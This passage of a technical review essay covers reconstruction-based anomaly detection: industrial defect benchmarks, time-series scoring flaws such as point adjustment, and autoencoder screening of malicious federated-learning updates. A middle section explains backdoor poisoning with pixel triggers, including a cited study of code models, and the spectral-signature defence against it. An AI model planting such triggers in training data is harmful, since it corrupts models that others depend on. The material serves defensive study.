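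Four of the top five entries built on INP-Former, which Heckler-Kram and colleagues class as distillation rather than reconstruction. In distillation, one network learns to reproduce another's features on normal images. Guo and colleagues treat distillation and feature reconstruction as the same thing, so whether reconstruction won the competition depends partly on how it is defined. None of the five was a plain pixel autoencoder.

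Most of the improvement seems to come from the features. SuperAD reconstructs nothing and needs no training. It stores normal features, as PatchCore does, but takes them from DINOv2, a newer pretrained encoder. It finished about six points behind the winner under familiar lighting and far ahead of PatchCore. The small amount of normal data Dinomaly2 needs is further evidence. With only eight normal images per category, or 120 in total, its AUC on MVTec AD was 0.987, compared with 0.999 with the full training set of 3,629. A network cannot learn much about a product from eight images, so most of the relevant knowledge must already be in the encoder.

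Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the features. All the winning entries used large images, and some had elaborate methods for setting thresholds and cleaning up error maps, so SuperAD's lead over PatchCore cannot be due to DINOv2 alone. The decoder's design also matters. Reverse distillation also rebuilds pretrained features, but its AUC on MVTec AD was about five points lower than Dinomaly2's. Dinomaly2 has both a newer encoder and a more restrained decoder, and the overall scores do not show how much each contributed. A larger encoder added only 0.001 to the AUC on each of MVTec AD and VisA, although there was little room left for improvement.

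Heckler-Kram and colleagues question whether large pretrained encoders can keep up with a production line, and no entrant in the main track reported running time or memory use. Some entrants also used different networks for different products, so their scores do not measure the performance of a single general detector.

The field has since moved further towards pretrained models. *A Survey of Recent Advances in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that until 2023 developers usually trained a separate detector for each product, but detectors based on models pretrained on web data now work across products without retraining. However, *ISP-AD*, which introduces a dataset of screen-printing defects partly collected on a factory floor, warns that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions and so overstate how well detectors would work in production.

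### Defects that look normal up close

Some defects are invisible in any single patch. If a bottle of orange juice has a cherry label, the juice and the label are each normal, and only the combination is wrong. A decoder that rebuilds each patch mainly from its surroundings may rebuild both correctly and so miss the defect. MVTec LOCO AD, a dataset of 3,644 images, contains logical anomalies like this one as well as physical damage.

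A second track of the VAND 3.0 Challenge used this dataset and allowed only one to eight normal images per category. The best entry reached an F1 of 0.936 for whole images, but random scores gave 0.773. The organisers calculated F1 at the best threshold for the test labels, and flagging every image gives 0.773 if about 63 per cent are abnormal. WinCLIP, an earlier method that compares images with text descriptions, reached only 0.780. Both winning entries used large pretrained models that can pick out objects and their parts. Heckler-Kram and colleagues add that nobody can check whether those models saw the test images during their original training.

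Faint defects cause a different problem in medical scans. Pinon and colleagues point out that many studies of brain scans test large, bright lesions, which reconstruction methods find easily. They consider small lesions of ordinary brightness a harder and more clinically relevant test. They cite a benchmark in which reconstruction methods located brain lesions better than the other methods tested, but it used tumours rather than small lesions, and for this task it left out methods that model the density of normal features. VAEs also tend to produce blurry images, so normal anatomy can have a noticeable reconstruction error, which may hide a faint lesion.

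### Poisoned training images

An attacker can also plant abnormal images in a training set. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* studied this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one attack, the attacker adds a grey pixel to pictures of aeroplanes, labels them "bird", and mixes them with the real birds. A classifier trained on this data still gets about 92 per cent of ordinary test images right, but it labels most aeroplanes with the grey pixel as birds.

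The defender does not know which label the attacker has targeted or what the trigger looks like. The defence takes these steps:

1. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the whole dataset, including any poisoned images.
2. For each label, the defender collects the feature vectors that a late layer of the classifier produces for the images with that label, and subtracts their mean.
3. A singular value decomposition of these centred vectors gives v, the direction along which they vary most.
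4. Each image's score is the square of its projection onto v.
5. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new classifier on the rest.

The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender thinks possible.

This works if the poisoned images are far enough from the clean ones to determine v. Let ε be the poisoned share of the images with a given label, Σ_D and Σ_W the covariances of the clean and poisoned features, and Δ the difference between their means. The covariance of the mixture is

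Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

Suppose 5 per cent of the images are poisoned, both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their means are 11 apart. The last term adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 121 = 5.7 to the variance along the line between the means. The variance is then 6.7 along this line and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so v follows the line. Poisoned images score about 110 on average, and clean ones score 1.3.

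If the means are 3 apart, the last term adds only 0.4. Any direction in which ordinary images have a variance of 2 would then dominate, and the defender would remove unusual but genuine birds. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* proves that the two groups are separable if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. To meet this condition, the means must be about 11σ apart when 5 per cent of the images are poisoned and about 24σ apart when 1 per cent are, because fewer poisoned images have less influence on v. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the defence may work at smaller distances.

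Reconstruction error would usually fail on these features because it measures only what the leading directions leave out. PCA fitted to the same mixture would keep v as its first direction, so it would reproduce the displacement that sets the poisoned images apart, as it did with the anomaly (50, −50) in the earlier example. To avoid this, the defender would have to fit PCA to images known to be clean.

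In the experiments, adding poisoned aeroplane images to the bird images raised the largest singular value of the centred features from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding poisoned car images to the cat images raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The second singular value rose much less in both cases, as expected if the poison stretches the features mainly in one direction.

The main results cover sixteen attacks, with 250 or 500 poisoned images each. The defence removed every poisoned image in nine of them. After retraining, the share of triggered images given the attacker's label was within one percentage point of the share for a classifier trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working, and the share fell from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for the clean classifier.

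The defence also discards many clean images. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each label, including labels the attacker hasn't targeted. If it catches all 250 poisoned images under one label, it also removes 3,500 of the 50,000 clean ones. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed after removal in these experiments, but it could fall more for a small or rare group of genuine images. The defender also has to guess the limit. If the attacker plants 500 images and the defender allows for 250, at least 125 stay in the training set.

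The same procedure did not work on raw pixels. This is cleaner evidence for the value of features than the industrial benchmarks, because the images and the scoring rule stayed the same. The suggested reason features worked better is that the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training encourages the classifier to amplify it. The length of the feature vector was not a good enough score either, because clean and poisoned images had substantially overlapping lengths. The experimenters chose the layer that removed the most poisoned images on average, which a real defender could not do, but they report that many of the later layers worked.

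Greater variety among the clean images could hide poisoned ones. To test this, the experimenters merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets". The defence still removed every poisoned car labelled as a pet in all eight tests. When they labelled poisoned pets as cars, at most six poisoned images remained.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models trained on computer code, also found that poisoning a small share of the data can be enough. Every attack it tested succeeded 100 per cent of the time, even with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned. At that rate, the distance the proof requires between clean and poisoned features depends on the number of labels. If all the poison falls under one of ten equal labels, as in CIFAR-10, it makes up about 10 per cent of that label's examples, and the required distance is about 8σ. With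 two equal labels, it makes up about 2 per cent, and the required distance rises to about 17σ.

Other attacks keep poisoned images from separating from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The test favoured the defender, who knew which label the attacker had targeted and flagged 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. The defence found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them at best. The paper suggests that the poisoned and clean features hardly separated. But overlap alone would not explain a count of zero, because flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15 of the 100. In those pairs, the poisoned images must have been closer to the class average along v than many clean ones.

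## How well does it flag abnormal stretches of time series?

A time series is a sequence of readings taken over time, such as a website's page views per minute or the water level in a tank. The operator has to cut a series into instances, which isn't necessary with images because each one is already an instance, before a detector can compress and rebuild them.

*Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Wani and Sarangi, 2026) describes the usual method, a sliding window, in its standard form. The first W readings make one instance. The window then moves by one reading to make the next, so a series of N readings gives N − W + 1 overlapping windows. The detector rebuilds and scores each window like any other instance.

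Wani and Sarangi distinguish three kinds of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single reading far from its expected value. A contextual anomaly is a value that would be normal at another time, such as heavy traffic at four in the morning. A collective anomaly is a run of readings that form an unexpected pattern, even if each reading is normal on its own.

Suppose a normal series repeats 0, 1, 0, −1, and the window length W is 4. Every normal window (a, b, c, d) has c = −a and d = −b, so PCA with two directions rebuilds it exactly. For any other window, the squared reconstruction error is ((a + c)² + (b + d)²)/2.

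| What happens | Window | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0 |
| Point anomaly, 5 instead of 1 | (0, 5, 0, −1) | 8 |
| Contextual anomaly, 1 instead of −1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Collective anomaly, sensor stuck at 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

PCA rebuilds the flat window perfectly because it lies in the same plane as the normal ones. This is complexity bias again, since a flat line is simpler than the normal pattern. Only the two windows that span the moment of failure have any error (0.5 each), so the detector can catch the start of the fault but not the rest.

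An operator usually wants a score for each moment, and most moments belong to W windows. In the example, PCA rebuilds (0, 5, 0, −1) as (0, 3, 0, −3), so the error is 2 at both the spike and the normal final reading. If the detector scores each moment only when it is the newest in its window, the spike and the normal reading two steps later both get a squared error of 4. If it averages the squared errors from all four windows containing each moment, the spike gets 4 and the normal reading gets 2. Averaging is more accurate here, but the detector has to wait for three more readings. Windows that do not overlap need much less computation. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) examines the choice between disjoint and overlapping windows for reconstruction-based detectors.

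### Donut and missing readings

Researchers who later applied spectral anomaly detection to model updates cited two time-series detectors as evidence that it worked. One was Donut, a VAE that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) presented in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*. Donut monitors business indicators with daily and weekly cycles, such as page views and orders. Xu and colleagues obtained 18 of these series from a large internet company, with one reading per minute, and tested it on three, with low, medium and high noise.

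Donut's windows cover 120 minutes, and its latent space has eight dimensions for the smoothest series and three for the others. Its score is the version of An and Cho's reconstruction probability that averages logarithms. Donut scores only the newest reading in each window because operators want to respond quickly.

Monitoring systems sometimes fail to record a reading. In the smoothest series, 0.41 per cent of readings were missing and another 0.41 per cent were anomalies. Each reading appears in 120 windows, so 6.9 per cent of windows contained at least one missing or anomalous reading. Donut deals with this in three ways.

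During training, it fills missing readings with zeros and leaves them out of the reconstruction loss, along with any anomalies that operators have labelled. The evidence lower bound becomes

E_q[Σ α_w log p(x_w|z) + β log p(z) − log q(z|x)]

where α_w is 0 for a missing or labelled reading and 1 for any other, and β is the share of readings in the window with α_w = 1. The network receives the damaged window but only has to rebuild its good readings. Donut also sets a random 1 per cent of normal readings to zero before each pass through the data, which gives the network more practice. When it scores a new window, it replaces the missing readings with its own reconstruction of them, keeps the recorded readings fixed, and repeats this ten times before computing the score.

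The change to the loss is a form of denoising that addresses the problem in the spike example, where one abnormal reading spoiled the reconstruction of a later normal one. Xu and colleagues found that this change accounted for most of Donut's improvement over an ordinary VAE trained only on windows with no missing or labelled readings. They concluded that training only on normal windows is a mistake for this task, because the detector will inevitably be given windows that are partly abnormal.

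Donut's best F1 without any labels was between 0.75 and 0.9 on the three series. In every comparison, it beat Opprentice, a supervised detector that feeds the scores of 14 traditional detectors into a random forest. Donut's lead over the ordinary VAE was large on the two smoother series and small on the noisiest one.

These F1 scores use the threshold that scores best on the test labels, so an operator should expect lower scores. Xu and colleagues also chose the latent dimensions by judgement, and say that it is difficult to choose them well without labels, but performance did not fall sharply even with 21 dimensions.

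### Ensembles of recurrent autoencoders

The second detector comes from *Outlier Detection for Time Series with Recurrent Autoencoder Ensembles* (Kieu, Yang and colleagues, 2019). A recurrent network processes a series one step at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. In a recurrent autoencoder, the encoder's last hidden state is the latent point, and the decoder rebuilds the series from it in reverse order.

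Kieu and colleagues had no clean training data, so a network could learn to reproduce the outliers it was meant to find. They therefore trained 40 autoencoders with different connections and scored each moment by the median of their 40 reconstruction errors. If five networks have errors of 6, 5, 5, 4 and 0.1 on an outlier, the fifth network has probably learned to copy it, but the median is still 5.

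Each step in a network can receive the hidden state from the previous step and from a step further back. Some of these links are removed at random so that the 40 networks differ, and the remaining links stay fixed throughout training. In one version, the networks train independently. In the other, the decoders all start from a combination of every encoder's last state, which takes much more memory.

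The tests used heart recordings from seven patients and the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), a collection of single-sensor series from several fields. The table gives average AUCs for the two ensembles and some competing methods.

| Method | NAB | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ensemble | 0.676 | 0.777 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.670 | 0.755 |
| Single recurrent autoencoder (LSTM) | 0.635 | 0.661 |
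| Ensemble of non-recurrent autoencoders | 0.585 | 0.662 |
| Matrix profile | 0.568 | 0.721 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.530 | 0.540 |

The ensembles performed best on average, but on NAB even the better one scored closer to random guessing than to a perfect ranking. Matrix profile, which uses no neural network and compares each stretch of a series with the most similar stretch elsewhere, beat every non-ensemble autoencoder on the heart recordings.

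Kieu and colleagues also report an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.923 for the shared ensemble on NAB, but local outlier factor scored 0.903 on the same measure with an almost random ranking. A random ranking scores roughly the share of positives in the data, so about 90 per cent of the readings must have counted as positives. Those were presumably the normal readings. If so, the figure is little evidence of how well the ensemble finds outliers.

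### One hit counts as a full detection

Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment to score Donut. This rule credits a detector with a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any moment within it, and scores moments outside such stretches individually, as usual. They argued that operators do not care how many minutes of an incident a detector flags, as long as it raises an alert soon enough. Point adjustment became the standard way to score time-series detectors.

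Point adjustment can raise scores substantially even for a real detector. In an example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the detector's output.

Point adjustment also inflates the scores of random guessing. A detector that flags a random 5 per cent of moments has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, chance of flagging at least one moment in a 100-step anomaly. Suppose a series of 10,000 moments contains five such anomalies. The random detector raises about 475 false flags and correctly flags about 25 anomalous moments, so its F1 before adjustment is 0.05. Point adjustment raises the number of correct flags to about 497 and F1 to 0.68. If the series instead contains a single 500-step anomaly, flagging a random 1 per cent of moments usually gives an adjusted F1 of about 0.91.

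*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested random anomaly scores on SWaT and WADI, two sets of sensor readings from water-system test-beds. The random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, as good as the best published detectors. Without adjustment, their F1 was 0.216 and 0.109. The paper recommends comparing every detector with an untrained network, and adjusting a stretch only if the detector flags at least K per cent of it, a rule called PA%K.

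Defenders of point adjustment accept that it inflates scores but still want a measure that reflects how operators use alarms. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) keeps the rule for this reason and adds two restrictions. The first counts each anomalous stretch as a single event, regardless of length. In the example with five anomalies, the random detector then has 5 correct detections and 475 false flags, a precision of about 1 per cent. The second accepts a detection only within the first k steps of the stretch. With k = 10, a detector that flags 5 per cent of moments at random catches a stretch only 40 per cent of the time.

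*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) agrees that a delay limit makes random guessing much less effective, though precision can still be unreasonably high. When one warning per anomaly is enough, it prefers a composite F-score, which combines the precision of individual flags with the share of abnormal stretches detected. The random detector in the example would score about 0.1 on this measure.

Donut's F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.9 are hard to interpret because they all include point adjustment, and Xu and colleagues did not compare Donut with random anomaly scores. Its lead over other detectors under the same rule is better evidence than its F1 scores, although point adjustment can favour a noisier detector.

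### Flaws in the benchmark data

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, criticised the data as well as the scoring. They found four problems in the most popular public datasets: anomalies that are trivial to find, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and anomalies that tend to come near the end of a series.

To show how easy the data were, they tried to solve each problem with a single line of code. A typical line compares the latest change with a moving average of recent changes plus a multiple of their standard deviation and a constant. Such lines solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark, or 86.1 per cent. For 193 of them, a single constant was enough. In some NASA series the signal suddenly goes flat, and checking for three equal readings in a row finds the anomaly. The same check would catch the stuck sensor that PCA missed in the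 earlier example.

Wu and Keogh found the constants by searching for values that solved each series, so an operator could not expect 86.1 per cent accuracy from a one-line detector. They acknowledge that a complicated method may be useful even if a simple one solves the same benchmark, but success on such data is weak evidence that the complicated method was necessary.

Other flaws affect every method. In three NASA series, a single anomalous stretch makes up more than half the test data. In one Yahoo series, part of a constant line is labelled abnormal and the rest normal, so a detector that flags the whole line is scored as raising false alarms. Wu and Keogh introduced the UCR archive as a replacement, on the principle that each test series should contain exactly one anomaly. A detector then only has to locate the anomaly, and its answer can be scored without a threshold.

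### PCA against deep networks

Point adjustment and easy data could have hidden a lack of progress. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, tested this by comparing published deep detectors with simple ones, including PCA reconstruction error. They used two water-system datasets, SWaT and WADI, and SMD, which contains readings from 28 servers. PCA kept 30 directions for the water systems and 10 for the servers, and treated the readings at each moment as one instance, with no window.

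The table gives F1 scores without point adjustment. OmniAnomaly is a VAE and USAD is a pair of autoencoders. GDN, the best deep detector on these data, predicts each sensor's next reading instead of reconstructing the current one.

| Method | SWaT | WADI, 127 sensors | WADI, 112 sensors | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.655 | 0.572 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.347 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.773 | 0.281 | 0.441 | 0.415 |
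| USAD | 0.772 | 0.279 | 0.535 | 0.426 |
| Length of the reading vector | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.513 | 0.404 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.080 |

PCA had the highest F1 on all four datasets. On the water systems, OmniAnomaly did no better than a score that measures the length of the vector of readings. With point adjustment, random scores reached an F1 of 0.963 on SWaT and beat every other method in the comparison.

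To investigate what the deep networks had learned, Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a single linear layer to imitate each network's outputs, then used that layer as the detector. GDN's F1 fell from 0.810 to 0.808 on SWaT and from 0.571 to 0.543 on the smaller version of WADI. On the same version of WADI, the F1 of TranAD, another deep detector, rose from 0.511 to 0.572. Any nonlinear structure the networks had learned therefore added little to separating these anomalies from normal data.

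PCA's lead is less secure than it appears in the table. Each F1 score uses the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test labels, and the errors are rescaled in whichever way suited each method best. Changing only the rescaling moved PCA's F1 on SWaT between 0.756 and 0.833. On area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on a single threshold, PCA scored 0.744 on SWaT, behind GDN at 0.762 and a small recurrent network at 0.792. PCA stayed ahead on the smaller version of WADI. The results support using PCA as a baseline that a deep detector has to beat, but they do not establish that PCA is always better.

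PCA also did well on single-sensor data, using windows of five readings and keeping two directions. On four blood-pressure series from the UCR archive, its F1 was 0.750, 0.974, 0.990 and 1.000. MERLIN, which searches for the stretch least like any other, scored 0.846, 0.987, 0.795 and 0.870 on the same series. Four similar series with artificial anomalies are too few to generalise from.

### Newer benchmarks and measures

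Liu and Paparrizos released TSB-AD in 2024 to address these criticisms. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a new autoencoder, describes it as 1,070 curated series from 40 earlier datasets. TSB-AD lists the series for tuning and final testing separately, so researchers cannot choose settings on the data they report. The test lists contain 350 single-sensor series and 180 multi-sensor series. *PaAno+* (2026) reports that 4.5 per cent of readings are anomalous in the single-sensor series and 5.0 per cent in the multi-sensor series. The benchmark does not use point adjustment. According to *PaAno* (2026), it also corrects inconsistent labels, including those that mark anomalies indistinguishable from normal data.

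Good results on TSB-AD don't necessarily carry over to live monitoring. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* follows the benchmark in rescaling each series by its overall mean and standard deviation, which are computed partly from future readings that an operator watching a live feed wouldn't have yet.

Researchers have also proposed many measures to replace point adjustment. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, used six benchmarks to test whether random scores could still do well on these measures. With one random attempt per series, they rarely did. Random scores reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's result on at most 11 per cent of series for affiliation-F1, which gives credit for flags close in time to an anomaly. The figure was at most 5 per cent for AUC-based measures, and at most 2 per cent for PA%K and measures based on precision and recall.

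Random scores did better on some measures when Lyu made several attempts and kept the best. Under affiliation-F1, they came close to the best detector on a quarter of series with three attempts and on 98 per cent with 41. Under AUC-based measures, they needed about 9 to 11 attempts to come close on a quarter of series. Results under PA%K and the precision-based measures hardly changed, except on NAB with many attempts.

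A series of 1,000 readings with one anomaly shows why. If someone generates ten sets of random scores and keeps the best, the anomaly will typically rank about 67th in that set. The AUC is then about 0.93, because the anomaly outranks most normal readings, but precision is only 1 in 67 at the threshold that catches it. The same inflation can affect real detectors, because many researchers try several networks, seeds and window lengths and report the best result.

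Wani and Sarangi argue that ordinary autoencoders miss subtle anomalies because training on average error teaches them mainly the large-scale shape of a series. Their network uses a wavelet transform to split the series into slow and fast components and measures the error in each, so a small disturbance confined to one component still produces a large error there. With 97,000 weights, it takes up 425 KB, against 13 MB for one earlier VAE, and is small enough for cheap monitoring devices. Wani and Sarangi report accuracy equal to or better than that of larger networks on NAB and Yahoo, but Wu and Keogh criticised both benchmarks, so the smaller size is better supported than any gain in accuracy.

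### Attacks on industrial systems

In industrial control, an anomaly may be an attack rather than a fault. The anomalies in the SWaT and WADI datasets come from attacks that researchers staged on water systems, so they are the closest in this field to the problem of malicious model updates.

An operator can't work out from an F1 score alone how many attacks a detector catches or how often it raises false alarms. If PCA's precision and recall on SWaT were both 0.833, it would catch 83 per cent of attack moments and wrongly flag about 2.3 per cent of normal ones, since attacks make up 12.2 per cent of the test data. A plant that took a reading every ten seconds would then get about 200 false flags a day, though many would probably come in runs that an operator could treat as one alarm. If precision and recall were also equal on the full version of WADI, PCA would miss half the attack moments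 and half its flags would be wrong.

Siffer and colleagues reported both rates in their test on network captures, but they applied a threshold directly to the share of connection requests, with no reconstruction, so their result does not show how well reconstruction error would work on the same traffic.

The choice of sensors can matter more than the choice of detector. Some studies of WADI use all 127 sensors and others use a subset, often without saying which ones they dropped or why. GDN's F1 rose from 0.347 with 127 sensors to 0.571 with 112, a larger difference than that between GDN and PCA on either version.

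Sarfraz and colleagues say that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable, a judgement they attribute to Keogh. One flaw may be that normal readings in the test data drift outside their training range. In their results, a check that flags any moment when a sensor leaves its training range had an F1 of 0.231, barely above the 0.217 from flagging everything. Point adjustment raised the check's score only to 0.234, so it had probably flagged most of the test data already, including normal readings.

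The people who staged the attacks also didn't have to evade these detectors. An attacker who knows how a plant computes its alarms could choose readings that stay close to the normal pattern.

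## How does it flag malicious model updates?

A detector for model updates assumes, like one for images, that normal instances lie close to a low-dimensional surface. Pictures of real things clearly vary in only a few ways, but it is less obvious why an update with millions of weights would. Most of the evidence that it does comes from research on how neural networks train, not from security research.

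### Do honest updates vary in only a few directions?

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves around the current weights. The Hessian's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the sharp directions, along which the loss curves most. A classifier with ten classes usually has about ten of them, and its loss is much flatter in other directions. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the sharp directions. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the share started small and quickly grew close to 1. The subspace these directions span also changed little after the first hundred or so steps, while the one spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

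This pattern would make random disturbances easier to detect. If honest updates to a network with 199,210 weights stayed within ten fixed directions, about 99.995 per cent of a random disturbance's squared length would lie outside them. A sign-flipping attack would not stand out this way, because −g lies along the same directions as g. To catch it, the detector must also account for where honest updates lie along those directions, as PCA did in the earlier example once the data were centred.

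Azam, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2022), in *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning*, looked for the pattern without using the Hessian. They trained networks centrally, collected the gradients from each epoch (one pass through the data), and applied PCA to them. A few components held 95 to 99 per cent of the variance, often as few as a tenth of the number of gradients. The number of components should be compared with the number of gradients rather than the number of weights, because 100 gradients cannot span more than 100 directions, however many weights the network has.

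Azam and colleagues used this similarity to reduce communication in federated learning. A client sends one full update, then sends a single number for each later update, the multiple of the old update that best matches the new one. When the angle between the old and new updates grows too large, the client sends a full update again. This scheme relies on similarity between one client's successive updates, whereas detection that compares clients depends on similarity between different honest clients' updates in the same round.

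The detectors described below learn from a model's weights at successive points in training, so the closest evidence comes from studies of weights. Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, saved the 78,330 weights of a small image classifier after each of 30 epochs. Five principal components held over 90 per cent of the variance, but 30 points on a random walk in a high-dimensional space would give about 89 per cent, because PCA makes any path of small steps look smooth. A second experiment is more convincing. The same network, retrained within a 15-dimensional subspace taken from the path, reached 85.2 per cent accuracy, against 83.8 per cent for ordinary training.

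### The largest directions may not be the useful ones

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, found that learning does not happen in the sharp directions. When they kept only the sharp component of each training step, the loss stopped falling. Training continued as well as before when they removed that component, even though it made up most of each gradient.

Both results can hold if the loss is shaped like a narrow valley. For example, suppose the loss is 100x² + y², which is steep along x and shallow along y, and noise from a random batch of examples has pushed the model to (0.1, 1). The loss there is 2 and the gradient is (20, 2), so 99 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies along x. Moving only along x can reduce the loss to 1. Reducing it further requires moving along y, which contributes 1 per cent of the squared length.

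*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports the same two results, though training without the sharp component often became unstable at larger learning rates. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) studies a different "bulk" subspace, identified from the training Jacobian, which describes how the final weights depend on the initial ones. Its finding that training fails when confined to that bulk therefore does not necessarily contradict these results.

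The finding also holds when several machines train separately and average their weights, as in federated learning. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) used four workers with IID data, each taking five steps between averages. Keeping only the sharp component of the averaged step stalled training, while removing that component made little difference.

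They also studied how the workers differ from their average. Their theory predicts that honest workers differ mainly along sharp directions, because random batches produce more noise there. If noise variance grows with curvature raised to a power between 1 and 2, a direction with 100 times the curvature has between 100 and 10,000 times the noise variance, although the local steps partly damp the resulting differences. In their experiments, the subspace spanned by the workers' recent differences from the average contained a substantial fraction of the gradient's sharp component.

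PCA fitted to honest updates from one round would therefore tend to keep the sharp directions. This helps the defender because most of the noise between honest clients then drops out of the reconstruction error. Losing the useful part of an update in compression does no harm, since the server averages the original updates, not the rebuilt ones.

However, the reconstruction error no longer indicates how much an update would help or hurt the model. An honest client's update may look abnormal because what the client learned from unusual data falls in the residual. A harmful change along the sharp directions, where the loss rises fastest, may have almost no error.

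The evidence for a small, stable set of directions is also weaker for language models. In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) split a batch of text in two and, for each weight matrix, compared the 128 leading directions of the gradient from each half. In a model with 160 million weights, only about 39 of the 128 were reproducible. The others changed with the choice of examples, and averaging over more examples did not make them well defined. The 128 directions held 42 to 81 per cent of the gradient's squared length, depending on the layer, so projecting onto them would leave a large residual even for honest training. Thomas compared directions within single matrices, not updates from different clients, so the figures do not apply directly to a federated detector.

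### The first detector used credit scores

The team behind the 2020 system had built a simpler one a year earlier. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, trained an autoencoder on weights that clients had sent before detection began. The server then used the squared reconstruction error of each new submission to decide how much weight to give it in the average. If client k has n_k examples and an error of E_k, its anomaly score and its weight in the average are:

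A_k = (1 + E_k) / (1 + smallest error in the round)

α_k = n_k A_k^(−L) / Σ n_j A_j^(−L)

The constant L controls how severely the server penalises a high error, and the tests used L = 2. Suppose 20 clients have equal amounts of data. The 14 honest clients have an error of 0, and the 6 abnormal ones have an error of 3. The abnormal clients have an anomaly score of 4, so with L = 2 each counts for a sixteenth as much as an honest client. Together they receive 2.6 per cent of the total weight instead of 30 per cent.

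Because of the 1 in the formula, this protection depends on the scale of the errors. If the abnormal clients' errors were 0.03 instead of 3, their scores would be only 1.03, and they would keep about 29 per cent of the weight. The ranking would be just as clear, but the server would hardly reduce the abnormal clients' weight.

A second version avoids this problem by rejecting every client whose anomaly score is above the round's average. The score increases linearly with the error, so this is the same as rejecting every client whose error is above the mean, whatever the scale.

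The tests used FEMNIST, a collection of about 800,000 handwritten characters from 3,500 people, with each writer as one client. Twenty clients took part in each round, 30 per cent of them abnormal. The abnormal clients flipped the signs of their weights, added random noise, or trained to increase the loss. The version with a threshold was nearly as accurate as ordinary averaging without attackers. Under sign-flipping, the detectors beat the geometric median, the best of the other defences tested, by 10 per cent or more. Li and colleagues reported accuracy but not how many abnormal clients the detector caught.

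To limit computation, the autoencoder took as input a surrogate vector of 3,000 weights chosen at random from the 9,216 in the last convolutional layer. The vector included no weights from the much larger fully connected layer that followed, so an attacker who trained the convolutional layers honestly and changed only the fully connected one would have had the same score as an honest client.

### The 2020 system learns from public data

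The first detector could learn to accept attacks if some of the early clients were malicious. Li and colleagues removed this risk in 2020 by having the server produce its own normal instances. The system works as follows:

1. The server trains the same kind of model on a public dataset, without any clients, and saves the weights after every update step.
2. It reduces each saved set of weights to a surrogate vector by sampling coordinates at random. It has to use the same coordinates throughout, because the detector expects each input to have a fixed meaning.
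3. It trains a VAE on these surrogate vectors. The encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 500 units, and the latent space has 100 dimensions.
4. In each federated round, it forms a surrogate vector from every client's update, passes it through the VAE, and records the reconstruction error.
5. It rejects every update whose error is above the mean for the round.
6. It combines the remaining updates by FedAvg.

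The VAE learns from updates produced by central training on mixed data, so an honest client's update can look unfamiliar if its non-IID data skews it towards that client's examples. Li and colleagues argue that this skew is small compared with the change an attacker has to make. They support this with plots of the latent space, in which honest updates lie near those from central training and malicious updates lie apart. As explained earlier, such plots are weaker evidence than they look that reconstruction error can separate the two.

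Random sampling works well against attacks that alter every weight, such as flipping every sign, because any sample of reasonable size contains many altered values. It can miss attacks that alter only a few weights. If a sample contains 3,000 of a model's million weights and an attack changes 1,000 weights, the sample contains about three changed weights on average and has a 5 per cent chance of containing none. Li and colleagues do not give the length of the surrogate vectors in the 2020 system. They chose random sampling because it takes little computation, and left better ways of shortening an update to future work.

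### Krum and the geometric median

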